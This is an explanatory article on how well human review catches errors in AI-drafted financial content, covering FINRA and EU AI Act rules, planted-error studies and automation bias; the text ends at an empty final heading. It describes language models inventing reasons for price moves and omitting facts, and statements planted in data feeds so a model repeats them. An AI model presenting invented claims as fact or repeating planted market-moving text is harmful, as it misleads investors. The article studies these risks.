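# What human review of AI-generated financial content actually catches

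## What is reviewed, who signs it off, and what the rules ask

Publishers and financial firms now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft some of what investors read about markets. Many say that a person reviews each draft before publication. The reviewer may be a news editor, a compliance officer or a senior analyst. The review ends in a sign-off, in which a named person approves the draft and takes responsibility for it.

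"Review" can mean editing prose or verifying facts. An editor can judge whether a text is clear, well ordered and grammatical by reading the text alone. Verifying facts requires checking each figure, quotation or claim against its source. Language models write fluent sentences whether or not the facts in them are right, so a draft can need almost no editing and still contain wrong numbers.

The measure of how well review works is its catch rate, the share of errors in drafts that reviewers find before publication. An escaped error is one that was in the draft, passed review and was published. A false alarm occurs when reviewers hold back or change a correct statement as if it were wrong. The most direct way to measure all three is a planted-error test, in which researchers put known errors into a text and count how many the reviewers find. Few of these tests have used editors of AI market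 commentary, and much of the evidence comes from other newsrooms or from fields such as medicine.

### The kinds of content

An earnings summary reports a company's quarterly revenue and profit, compares them with last year's, and sometimes includes the company's forecast. A price report describes how the price of a share, currency or crypto token moved over the past few hours and usually offers a reason. Many price reports, including the AI-written ones on the crypto news site CoinDesk, also give technical signals, which are statements about future prices based on past prices and trading volumes. For instance, a "support level" is a price at which buyers supposedly step in, and an "overbought" reading supposedly means that a price has risen too far too fast.

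Bullet-point summaries appear above a longer article, often one that a human reporter wrote. Research notes are analyses of a company or industry by a broker or bank, commonly with a view on whether to buy. Client material includes presentations, fund commentaries, portfolio letters and the financial models behind them. Summarizing seems to be the main use of generative AI inside brokerage firms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, surveyed its members, and FINRA's *GenAI*, the chapter on generative AI in its 2026 oversight report, ranks "Summarization and Information Extraction" as their top use.

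Some of these products are much easier to check than others. An editor can compare a bullet point with the article below it, or an earnings figure with the company's release, in a minute or two. But no document exists that would confirm or refute a price report's claim that a token fell "as traders took profits".

### From data feed to correction

In an invented example, a manufacturer reports quarterly revenue of $412 million, up from $389 million a year earlier, and a news site has a model write the story.

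The numbers come through a data feed from a vendor that copies them from the company's release. The vendor may have mistyped a number, or may supply last year's revenue as first published even though the company has since restated it. The site's staff will not see the mistake unless someone opens the release. They would at least know where to look if the draft came with its provenance, a record of the source of each figure, quotation or claim.

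Feeds also carry text, such as press releases, social media posts and analysts' remarks. Someone who owns the stock can place a statement there in the hope that the model will repeat it. A manipulation-prone claim is one whose publication would profit someone by moving a price, whether or not the claim is true. An editor who confirms that such a claim is accurate therefore still hasn't established who wants it published and why now. A reporter who knows the company is far more likely to ask this than a copy editor.

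Next the model writes its draft. It may state that revenue rose 6% "from the previous quarter" when the comparison is with the previous year. It may add a reason for the growth that appears in none of its sources. FINRA uses the common term "hallucination" for inaccurate or misleading output presented as fact. Or the draft may leave out that the company cut its forecast. The omission is the hardest of these faults to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

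The editor who opens the draft is the first person who can notice these errors. One look at the release is enough to find the mistaken comparison, but the editor has to read the whole release to find the missing forecast, which uses up much of the time the model saved. An editor who has seen fifty sound drafts in a row may well skip that reading. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss what it leaves out, instead of checking for oneself. The editor can also make the draft worse by misreading a table and "correcting" the 6% to another figure.

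Sign-off comes after the check, though on a small site one person may do both within a few minutes. At a bank or broker, the approver is often more senior than the checker and sees the finished page but not the sources. The approver can then judge tone, balance and legal risk, but has to trust that someone compared the numbers with the sources. If nobody did, the result is rubber-stamp approval, which is approval without the checking that readers and regulators assume took place.

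Errors can still enter after approval. The site's software may produce a headline, phone alert or translation from the approved text, and if a model writes it, no reviewer has seen the wording. Partner sites and brokers' apps then take copies, usually automatically. Their staff have little reason to check the text again because they have paid for finished copy, which leaves readers, rival reporters and the manufacturer's investor relations department as the people who might still notice a mistake. If one of them complains, the site corrects its own page, but copies elsewhere may keep the old figure permanently. Corrections are a poor measure of review because they record only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. A site may have few corrections because its editors are careful or because its readers are inattentive.

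### How common AI drafting is

Chainstory, a public relations firm, examined 80,000 articles on five sites that cover crypto and finance. In the first half of 2025, 48% of the sites' articles carried a disclosure of AI use, according to Derrick's crypto.news article *Chainstory*. *Nearly half of crypto stories written by AI* (Roush, 2025) gives the shares by site: 54.8% at Investing.com, 48.8% at The Defiant, 18.3% at Benzinga, 13.4% at CoinDesk and 9.6% at Bitcoin News.

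The five sites' individual shares are more informative than the pooled figure of 48%. Their unweighted average is 29%, and the pooled figure can reach 48% only if Investing.com and The Defiant together supplied roughly four-fifths of the articles or more. "Nearly half" therefore describes one or two prolific publishers better than it describes crypto newsrooms in general. Chainstory picked the five sites because they have explicit disclosure policies, and it acknowledged that the true numbers, on these sites and elsewhere, could be higher or lower. The disclosures also don't distinguish stories that a model wrote from stories that a reporter wrote with a model's help, so "written by AI" covers both.

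Chainstory also has a commercial interest. It is a PR firm, paid to get clients into the press, and a striking statistic about newsrooms is good advertising for it. The crypto.news article was not wholly independent either, since Derrick, who edited it, was among the editors Chainstory had interviewed. None of this makes the count wrong, and others could repeat it because the labels are public. But it counts only labels, which don't show whether anyone checked the text.

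More recent figures are narrower in scope. *Crypto news sites using AI to produce content* (Roush, 2026) relays a November 2026 report by Rob Waugh of the trade publication Press Gazette that several sites appear to have replaced reporters with AI. On the site Decrypt, a byline called "Decrypt Agent" appeared in March 2026, and the site laid off multiple writers in July. By October 20 the byline had 625 articles, close to three a day. A careful editor could verify three short articles a day, but the layoffs affect how many people who know the subject remain to do it.

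The newest figures on client material come from a 2026 survey by Macabacus of its own users. Macabacus sells productivity software to finance teams, so it stands to gain from worry about unchecked documents. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents use AI daily or weekly to generate financial models and client presentations, and that 85% spend half an hour or more checking the output before it goes to a client. Only 23% of firms had what Macabacus counts as comprehensive guardrails, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand compliance and a structured review workflow.

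In the same survey, 62% believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker within the past year, and 46% of that group chose the description "probably, but no one noticed". These answers reflect suspicion and can't be used as a count of actual errors, although people who work with these documents every day may have good grounds for suspicion. Among analysts and associates, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the vice presidents, directors and managing directors who tend to review that work.

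### FINRA's rules for brokers

In the United States, the clearest requirement for human approval applies to brokerage firms. FINRA does not regulate news publishers that are not brokers, however many investors read them.

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a registered principal, a supervisor who holds the appropriate FINRA qualification, to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A retail communication is any written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, so a newsletter or a public web page qualifies. Rule 2210 also allows a supervisory analyst to approve research reports instead. Rule 2241 covers conflicts of interest in equity research, and Rule 1220 covers the registration and examinations of supervisory analysts, as FINRA's *Research Analyst Rules* explains.

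FINRA's Rule 2241 defines a research report as a written analysis of the shares of individual companies or industries that gives a reader enough information to base an investment decision on. The definition excludes commentaries on economic, political or market conditions, discussions of broad indices, and technical analyses of supply and demand for a sector, index or industry. Rule 2210 waives advance approval for these excluded types if they make no investment recommendation, and for any other retail communication that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products. Firms may supervise such communications as they supervise correspondence, meaning letters and emails sent to 25 or fewer retail investors.

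A principal must approve a recommendation to buy one company's shares before publication, but generally does not need to approve a daily market wrap or a chart-based analysis of a whole sector. Daily market wraps are also among the easiest things for a language model to produce in bulk.

The exemption doesn't change the content standards. Every communication must be fair and balanced and give a sound basis for evaluating the facts. Firms may not make false, exaggerated or misleading claims. They also may not predict performance, with narrow exceptions such as a price target in a research report, if the target has a reasonable basis and the report discloses the method. A sentence saying that an index is overbought and due to fall could breach the rule against predictions, and FINRA holds firms as responsible for AI-generated communications as for human ones. But when no principal has to approve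 a piece in advance, the breach may go unnoticed until after investors have read it.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), issued on July 9, proposes to loosen the requirement further. Instead of mandatory advance approval, each firm would write its own procedures, deciding by risk which retail communications a principal must review before use. Firms would weigh factors such as the product's complexity, the preparer's qualifications and whether the text makes a recommendation. Retail research reports would still be reviewed before use. One reason FINRA gave is that the present rule is difficult to apply to AI-generated material, and that the speed and volume of this material add to the difficulty. It also said that commenters find mandatory approval by a principal incongruous with extensive use of AI for review. This is a commercial instance of the problem AI researchers call scalable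 oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check by themselves. The notice requests comments by September 11, 2026, and does not itself change the rule.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report is softer still, listing sensible practices that firms "may want to consider". These include storing prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model they used and when, and having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors or bias. FINRA released the report on December 9, 2025, and it covers generative AI much more fully than the previous year's edition, according to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Debevoise.

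### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, anyone who uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text, and publishes that text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. Disclosure is not required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under this rule, a publisher can therefore skip the review if it labels the text.

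The labelling rule clearly covers financial content. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial services firm that publishes AI market commentary on investment issues of public interest without substantive human editorial review. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 include economic and financial developments among matters of public interest. They list AI-manipulated investor reports on a listed company's website as text that needs a label unless someone has reviewed it. The rule applies even if the text is behind a paywall. But it doesn't cover a good part of client material. Advertising copy generally falls outside it, as do a consultant's advice to a single client and a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it.

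The Commission's definition of review is stricter than anything in FINRA's texts. One or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not qualify. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a second AI system edits a site's articles and a human then superficially checks the grammar, so the difference between editing prose and verifying facts now has legal consequences. The exception is also void if an AI system alters the substance of a text after approval. The manufacturer's earnings story would lose the exception if a model rewrote the story on the way to a partner site and nobody reviewed it again.

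Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026, a date that has also passed, to meet a separate duty in Article 50(2) to put machine-readable marks in AI output. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes that delay and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The guidelines carry less legal weight than the article they interpret. When the European Commission (2026) approved their content on July 20, it said it would formally adopt them once all language versions were ready, and that they would apply only from then.

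### Whether anyone must show that review finds errors

None of these texts requires it. Each one regulates who approves the content or what the approver should do, and calls for records that would look the same whether the check was careful or careless.

Rule 2210 requires a firm to keep a copy of the communication, the dates of use, the name of any principal who approved it and the date of approval. The firm must also record the source of any statistical table, chart or graph, but not the source of a number in a sentence. It need not record what the principal checked, changed or overlooked. The proposed replacement would also require evidence that the firm carried out its review procedures, but a firm could meet that requirement with a complete set of approvals even if no reviewer had caught anything. Of all the FINRA material, the oversight report comes closest to measurement. It suggests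 regular checks for errors, but these are checks on the model's output, so a firm could follow the suggestion fully and never learn how often its reviewers miss something.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for Article 50 requires less paperwork than its first draft did. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. The first draft would have required publishers relying on the editorial exception to keep logs identifying the human reviewer and the approval date, as JD Supra's *EU AI Act* noted at the time. Under the final code, signatories without established editorial procedures must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and measures they devote to review, but they need not document the review of individual texts. Media companies already subject to editorial standards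 may rely on their existing procedures. A regulator who doubts that anyone fact-checked a particular price report may therefore find no record of the check, and a reader sees only that the report has no label.

FINRA's filing reviews also produce figures on what human approval misses. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one before filing. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 required filings that firms had already put into use and found 10% of them, about 17,000, noncompliant. Of another 4,501 that firms had to file before use, 24% were noncompliant.

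These figures can't be turned into a catch rate, because the notice doesn't say how many faults principals found and removed before filing. "Noncompliant" also includes technical violations as well as false or misleading language, the filings concern particular products such as mutual funds, and FINRA did not separate AI drafts from human ones. Brokers in their first year made 889 of the noncompliant filings behind the 24% figure, about four-fifths of them, and 69% of everything those brokers filed was noncompliant. That suggests either that a principal's experience with the rules matters a great deal or that new firms write worse drafts, but the data don't show which. The sample also misses much routine commentary. Firms need not file a piece that doesn't recommend or promote anything, or one built on a template they have already filed if they change only the statistics and the non-predictive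 account of market events, which are the parts a language model would most naturally fill in.

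## How a catch rate is measured, and how many planted errors people find

FINRA's filing reviews give the share of approved communications that still had problems. That share depends on the reviewers' catch rate, but also on how many faulty drafts reached them and how many sound drafts they turned away.

Let p be the share of drafts with a material error, meaning one that could change what an investor concludes. Let d be the catch rate, counted here as the share of those faulty drafts that reviewers stop. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound drafts that they stop by mistake. Reviewers miss a fraction 1 − d of the faulty drafts, so a fraction p(1 − d) of all drafts gets through wrong. They pass a fraction 1 − f of the sound drafts, so (1 − p)(1 − f) of all drafts gets through right. The share of approved items that are still wrong is the first quantity divided by the sum of the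 two:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table works this out for 1,000 drafts under two sets of invented figures. In both, f is 5%.

| Out of 1,000 drafts | p = 10%, d = 60% | p = 2%, d = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 100 | 20 |
| Faulty drafts that reviewers stop | 60 | 6 |
| Faulty drafts that escape | 40 | 14 |
| Sound drafts that reviewers stop | 45 | 49 |
| Approved items | 895 | 945 |
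| Share of approved items still wrong | 4.5% | 1.5% |

If a publisher moved from the first column to the second by switching to a better model, its published errors would fall by about two-thirds, even though its reviewers would catch half as large a share of errors as before. Someone who checked only the published items would probably conclude that review had improved. The weaker review would show when the drafts got worse again. If a bad data feed pushed p back up to 10% while d stayed at 30%, 70 errors would escape among 925 approved items, or 7.6%.

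In the first column, reviewers stop 60 faulty drafts and 45 sound ones, so most of their objections are right. In the second, about eight in nine objections are mistaken.

Review lowers the share of wrong items only if the catch rate (the share of wrong items held back) is higher than the false-alarm rate (the share of correct items held back). An editor who held back one draft in five at random would have a rate of 20% for both, and the approved items would be wrong as often as the drafts were. A catch rate alone therefore can't show whether reviewers can tell wrong items from correct ones.

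The formula assumes that a stopped draft is never published, but editors usually repair it and publish it. In the first column, they would then publish all 1,000 items, with the same 40 errors plus any they introduced while editing the 45 sound drafts. The formula also counts drafts, while most experiments count errors. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, and each catch is independent, they will catch all the errors in a draft with three only about 22% of the time.

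### Why corrections don't give the answer

To calculate d, a publisher needs to know how many errors reviewers caught and how many escaped. Published corrections give neither number, because they leave out the errors reviewers caught and, at newspapers, cover very few of those that escaped.

The journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed 3,600 people with firsthand knowledge of the events in newspaper stories, according to Slate. About 69% replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of those the replies covered. The papers had corrected 23 of those 1,220 stories, less than 2%, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed ones. Maier accepted the respondents' judgment of what was wrong, which may have inflated the number of errors, but they would have to be mistaken nearly all the time to account for so few corrections.

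At that rate, the 40 escaped errors in the first column would lead to fewer than one correction on average, and so would the 14 in the second. Market commentary may have a lower correction rate than newspapers, because a report on why a token fell seldom has a source who knows the facts firsthand and has a reason to complain.

Researchers still use corrections to judge editing. Justin Martin and Ralph Martins used them to study five newspapers that had outsourced their copy editing, including the Hartford Courant and the Toronto Star, according to the American Press Institute. But a rise in corrections after outsourcing could also mean that reporters are making more mistakes.

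### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A publisher can estimate d on its ordinary drafts by having two people each review them without conferring. The method comes from *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976), a one-page note by the mathematician George Polya.

Suppose the first reviewer found 12 errors, the second found 10, and 6 were on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, or 60%. If the first reviewer is equally good at finding all the other errors, then 12 is 60% of the total, and the total is about 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. By the same method, the second reviewer's catch rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

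If one reviewer finds A errors, the other finds B, and C of those are the same, the estimated total is AB/C. *Proofreading Mistakes* (Weisstein) gives the estimated number that both missed as (A − C)(B − C)/C. Polya derived the estimate by treating each count as equal to its expected value, but small counts can differ greatly from their expected values. One fewer error in common would have raised the estimated total from 20 to 24, and one more would have lowered it to 17. Klazar (2025) built a combinatorial model in *Cardinalities in proofreading* to estimate how well the approximation performs.

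The formula assumes that the two reviewers' chances of noticing an error are independent, which Polya called an essential assumption. It fails if the second reviewer can see the first one's marks, or if some errors are harder to find than others. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, written for Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that digitizes books, notes that when some errors are harder to find, the formula underestimates how many remain.

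The bias can be large. Suppose there are 20 errors, and each reviewer finds 90% of the 10 easy ones and 20% of the 10 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, with 8.5 in common. The formula then estimates a total of about 14 errors, with fewer than one missed by both reviewers, when they actually both miss between six and seven. Their agreement comes mostly from the easy errors, so it doesn't show that few errors remain.

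Experiments on teams suggest that people tend to miss the same errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports one in which individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. If the three people's misses had been unrelated, the team would have missed only 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%, and found 95%. The paper also cites a test on computer code in which individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%, while unrelated misses would have given 54%. Polya's estimate of the errors that remain is therefore best read as a minimum.

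Reviewers can also find mostly different errors. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists separately read 100 reports of medical trials and looked for statements that could not both be true. They found 479 contradictions, 62% of which were each noticed by only one scientist. With so little agreement, a fourth reader would very likely have found more.

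### How planted-error tests work

Researchers who plant the errors know how many there are, so they don't have to estimate the total. Few also include passages without errors, which would let them count false alarms. The estimated catch rate becomes more precise as more errors are planted. A desk that finds 12 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. With 100 planted errors, the margin shrinks to about 10 percentage points either way.

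The choice of planted errors can also make a catch rate misleading. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) explain in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that people who plant errors favor ones that are simple to define and may not think of some kinds that arise naturally. They say planted errors should match the types, frequencies and visibility of real ones. Language models make mistakes that people rarely do, such as inventing a reason for a price move, so a publisher would have to draw its planted errors from a record of its own model's mistakes.

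In the tests that follow, reviewers checked human work in medicine, accounting and software. None of the tests used AI-written financial text or the editors who approve it, and the results can't show how people respond to knowing that a machine wrote the draft.

### Reviewers at medical journals

Scientific journals send papers to outside experts, called peer reviewers, before deciding whether to publish them. In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a British medical journal, and her colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish, inserted eight deliberate errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The median reviewer among the 221 who responded spotted two errors, a catch rate of 25%. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. Hiding the authors' identities from reviewers, or making reviewers sign their reports, had no effect on the number of errors they found.

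A larger trial at the same journal gave similar results. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes 607 reviewers who each received the same three papers, with nine major and five minor errors of method in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Training between papers made little difference. In Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of trials up to April 2022, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These averages come from a single trial, in which Cochrane has low confidence.

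These rates may understate how many errors the reviewers could find. Peer reviewers mainly judge whether a paper deserves publication, and one who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But in the BMJ trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection generally found fewer errors than those who did.

A paper's conclusion affects how closely reviewers check it. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers each received one of two versions of a trial report. The versions were identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the positive version's identical methods more highly. The experiment didn't test whether editors go easier on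 a market story with a satisfying explanation, but they might, which is a good reason to plant errors in stories both with and without one.

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) measured false alarms as well as catches. It examined the peer reviews of 119 manuscripts describing medical trials, using omissions already in the manuscripts rather than planted errors. Experienced specialists first determined which essential information each manuscript lacked, such as how patients were assigned to treatments. The researchers then checked whether the journals' reviewers had pointed out those omissions.

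The reviewers flagged 20% of the incompletely reported items and raised concerns about 23% of the complete ones. On this measure they did no better than chance. However, the specialists counted an item as incomplete only if the missing detail would seriously hamper later researchers, so some of the reviewers' concerns about complete items may have been reasonable requests for more detail. The reviewers were better at distinguishing switched outcomes, where a trial reports a different main result from the one it registered in advance. They flagged only 11% of the switches but raised few false alarms, about 2%.

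The same study shows that a higher d can come with a higher f. Junior researchers with brief training and an online checklist flagged 86% of the incomplete items, but also 39% of the complete ones.

The lowest catch rate comes from a task that seems easy. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for contradictions in the tables and figures of one published heart study. The study contained 39, all made by its own authors. One table gave a change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7. Readers could find that mistake by subtracting numbers on the page, and the same sort of subtraction would check the year-on-year column of an earnings table.

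The readers missed 95.3% of the contradictions, and 62% of the readers found none. Even the contradiction noticed most often was missed by 82%. Half the participants were medical students and the median reading time was 20 minutes, which partly explains the result, but the median number of contradictions found by the other participants was also zero. Only 30% later described looking for contradictions in both of the paper's first two tables. Many had read the results for their meaning or compared the treatment groups, despite the instruction to look for discrepancies.

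### Accountants, auditors and spreadsheets

The tests closest to finance involve spreadsheets, which also underlie much client material. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected these experiments for decades. His paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that people found an average of 60% of the errors across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. For software code, he reports that a person working alone finds 20% to 40% of errors.

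The 60% figure doesn't seem to result from planting the errors. Aurigemma and Panko used spreadsheets that business students had built from a written description of a company. The spreadsheets contained 97 accidental errors, and other students, each checking one spreadsheet, found 56% of them. They found 69% of slips in carrying out a correct plan but only 48% of errors in the plan itself, which made up 84% of all the errors. The automatic error-flagging features of two software tools were almost useless on the same errors, although such tools had done well on planted ones.

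In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) gave a workbook with 42 planted errors to 13 professionals, including eight accountants, two financial analysts and an actuary, and to 34 accounting and finance students. The workbook covered payroll, office expenses and projections. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors in an average of 28 minutes, and the students corrected 58%.

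The 72% is probably near the upper end of what a publisher could hope for. The participants knew they were looking for errors, had no other copy waiting, and had the company's rules in writing. Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each person opened. People who inspected a larger share of the cells tended to correct more errors, and that share accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors people corrected.

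The professionals also didn't always correct the errors they noticed. One cell in the projections used the wrong figure from another sheet. Of the professionals, 38% corrected it, while another 46% noticed the error but replaced it with a different one, which a newsroom would then have published. Counting detections alone would give a catch rate of 84% for that cell.

Auditors review each other's working papers, the files that document how they examined a company's accounts. In experiments, they have rarely found more than half of the planted errors. *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) found that audit seniors detected more mechanical errors, while the managers above them detected more conceptual ones. A senior approver at a bank might likewise catch a flawed argument but miss a wrong figure, particularly without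 the sources at hand.

Practice in doing the work seems to help reviewers find mechanical errors. Staff auditors who had first prepared basic audit tests found more of the planted mechanical errors than auditors who only reviewed, according to *The effect of off-site audit work on the judgment quality and development*. If the result carries over to publishing, editors who stop writing earnings stories because a model writes them would gradually lose some of their ability to check them. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about errors, and that staff and senior auditors did not differ in this.

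### The errors people find most and least

People are best at catching errors that look wrong on their own. In proofreading, they find about 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that do, such as "love" for "live", according to *Thinking is Bad* (2008). They find a far smaller share of grammatical errors. Language models rarely misspell anything, so AI drafts will contain few of the errors that proofreaders find most easily.

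A wrong number usually looks as plausible as the right one. Aurigemma and Panko reproduce results from an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people, who averaged nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience, found 37% of 15 planted errors. They found 57% of the formulas that did arithmetic in the wrong order, but only 32% of typing errors in the data. The catch rate was 15% for a number stored as text, which can drop out of a total without any visible sign.

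Experience doesn't always help people catch a missing zero. One formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook was meant to flag spending above 70,000 but had a limit of 7,000, although instructions on the sheet gave the correct figure. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell twice, and none of them fixed it on the second look. Bishop and McDaid suggest that they understood the formula's logic so readily that they didn't examine the number inside it. With only 13 professionals, the difference could be due to chance, but an editor who knows what an earnings story should say could easily overlook a wrong number in the same way.

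Reviewers also find more of the errors they think matter. The professionals corrected 85% of violations of company rules but only 17% of clerical errors such as misspellings, which most of them considered irrelevant. In an earlier experiment with a very similar workbook, the researchers told students that there might be spelling errors, and those students found 66% of the clerical errors.

Omissions are among the hardest errors to find. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) recounts a 1999 inspection test by Panko in which people found omissions much less often than other errors. Anderson's results seem to contradict this, since the error his participants found most often, at 58%, was a formula that left out a variable. This may be because the rest of a spreadsheet can show what a formula should include. An editor has no such hint when a story leaves out a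 cut in the company's forecast. Similarly, the BMJ reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study, while the error they reported most was biased assignment of patients to treatments.

Because catch rates vary this much by error type, a desk's overall catch rate, d, depends on the mix of errors in its drafts. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of visible slips and 10% of omissions. If 80% of the errors are slips and the rest are omissions, d is 70%. If a new model removes most of the slips, so that 80% of the remaining errors are omissions, d falls to 25%, even though the reviewers are working as carefully as before.

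## Why reviewers approve AI drafts they have not checked

The accountants who searched spreadsheets for planted errors knew to look for them, but an editor who opens an AI draft usually expects it to be sound. Psychologists measured how that expectation affects checking long before language models existed.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight with or without a computer aid. People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed 3% of those events, according to the newsletter Less Clicks. Researchers call such misses errors of omission. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and the military, attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention, according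 to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). If they are right, a busy reviewer will first cut back on checking whatever the machine seems to handle well.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial in mid-2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

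Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

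But the trial had no group working without AI. A physician who recognized and ignored a wrong recommendation still lacked the good advice the other group had on that case, so some of the 14 points may reflect the absence of that advice rather than trust in bad advice. In a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about how far to trust each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points. Physicians can evidently reject some of the bad advice they would otherwise accept.

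Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first of their three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the chatbot randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a brief explanation.

People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

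The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused mistakes. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better, but it probably understates the effect on people who consulted the chatbot, because it includes those who never opened it.

Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

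People rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they were given money for correct answers and feedback on each one. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. Editors seldom learn after each draft whether they judged it correctly.

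Work in a student newsroom is closer to editing than solving puzzles is. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned local news stories into short videos, mostly with scripts drafted by a GPT-4 tool. A faculty member acting as editor found 15 major faults in the students' first versions, which meant reshooting the whole video, and 19 minor ones. She traced 11 of the major faults and 15 of the minor ones to the AI. The students had spoken these lines on camera, so they couldn't have skimmed past them. When she asked why they had kept phrases such as "a little bird told me", the typical reply was "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the tool also accepted flawed suggestions.

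The students used the AI tool for 20 of their 26 videos, and the AI accounted for 26 of the 34 faults. Those shares are about equal, so the count doesn't show that the AI's scripts were worse than the students' own. Still, trained journalists let through faults that a second person then noticed. Most were faults of tone, length or clarity, which an editor can catch without consulting a source. The most common was a script that sounded like an advertisement.

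### Missing what the draft leaves out

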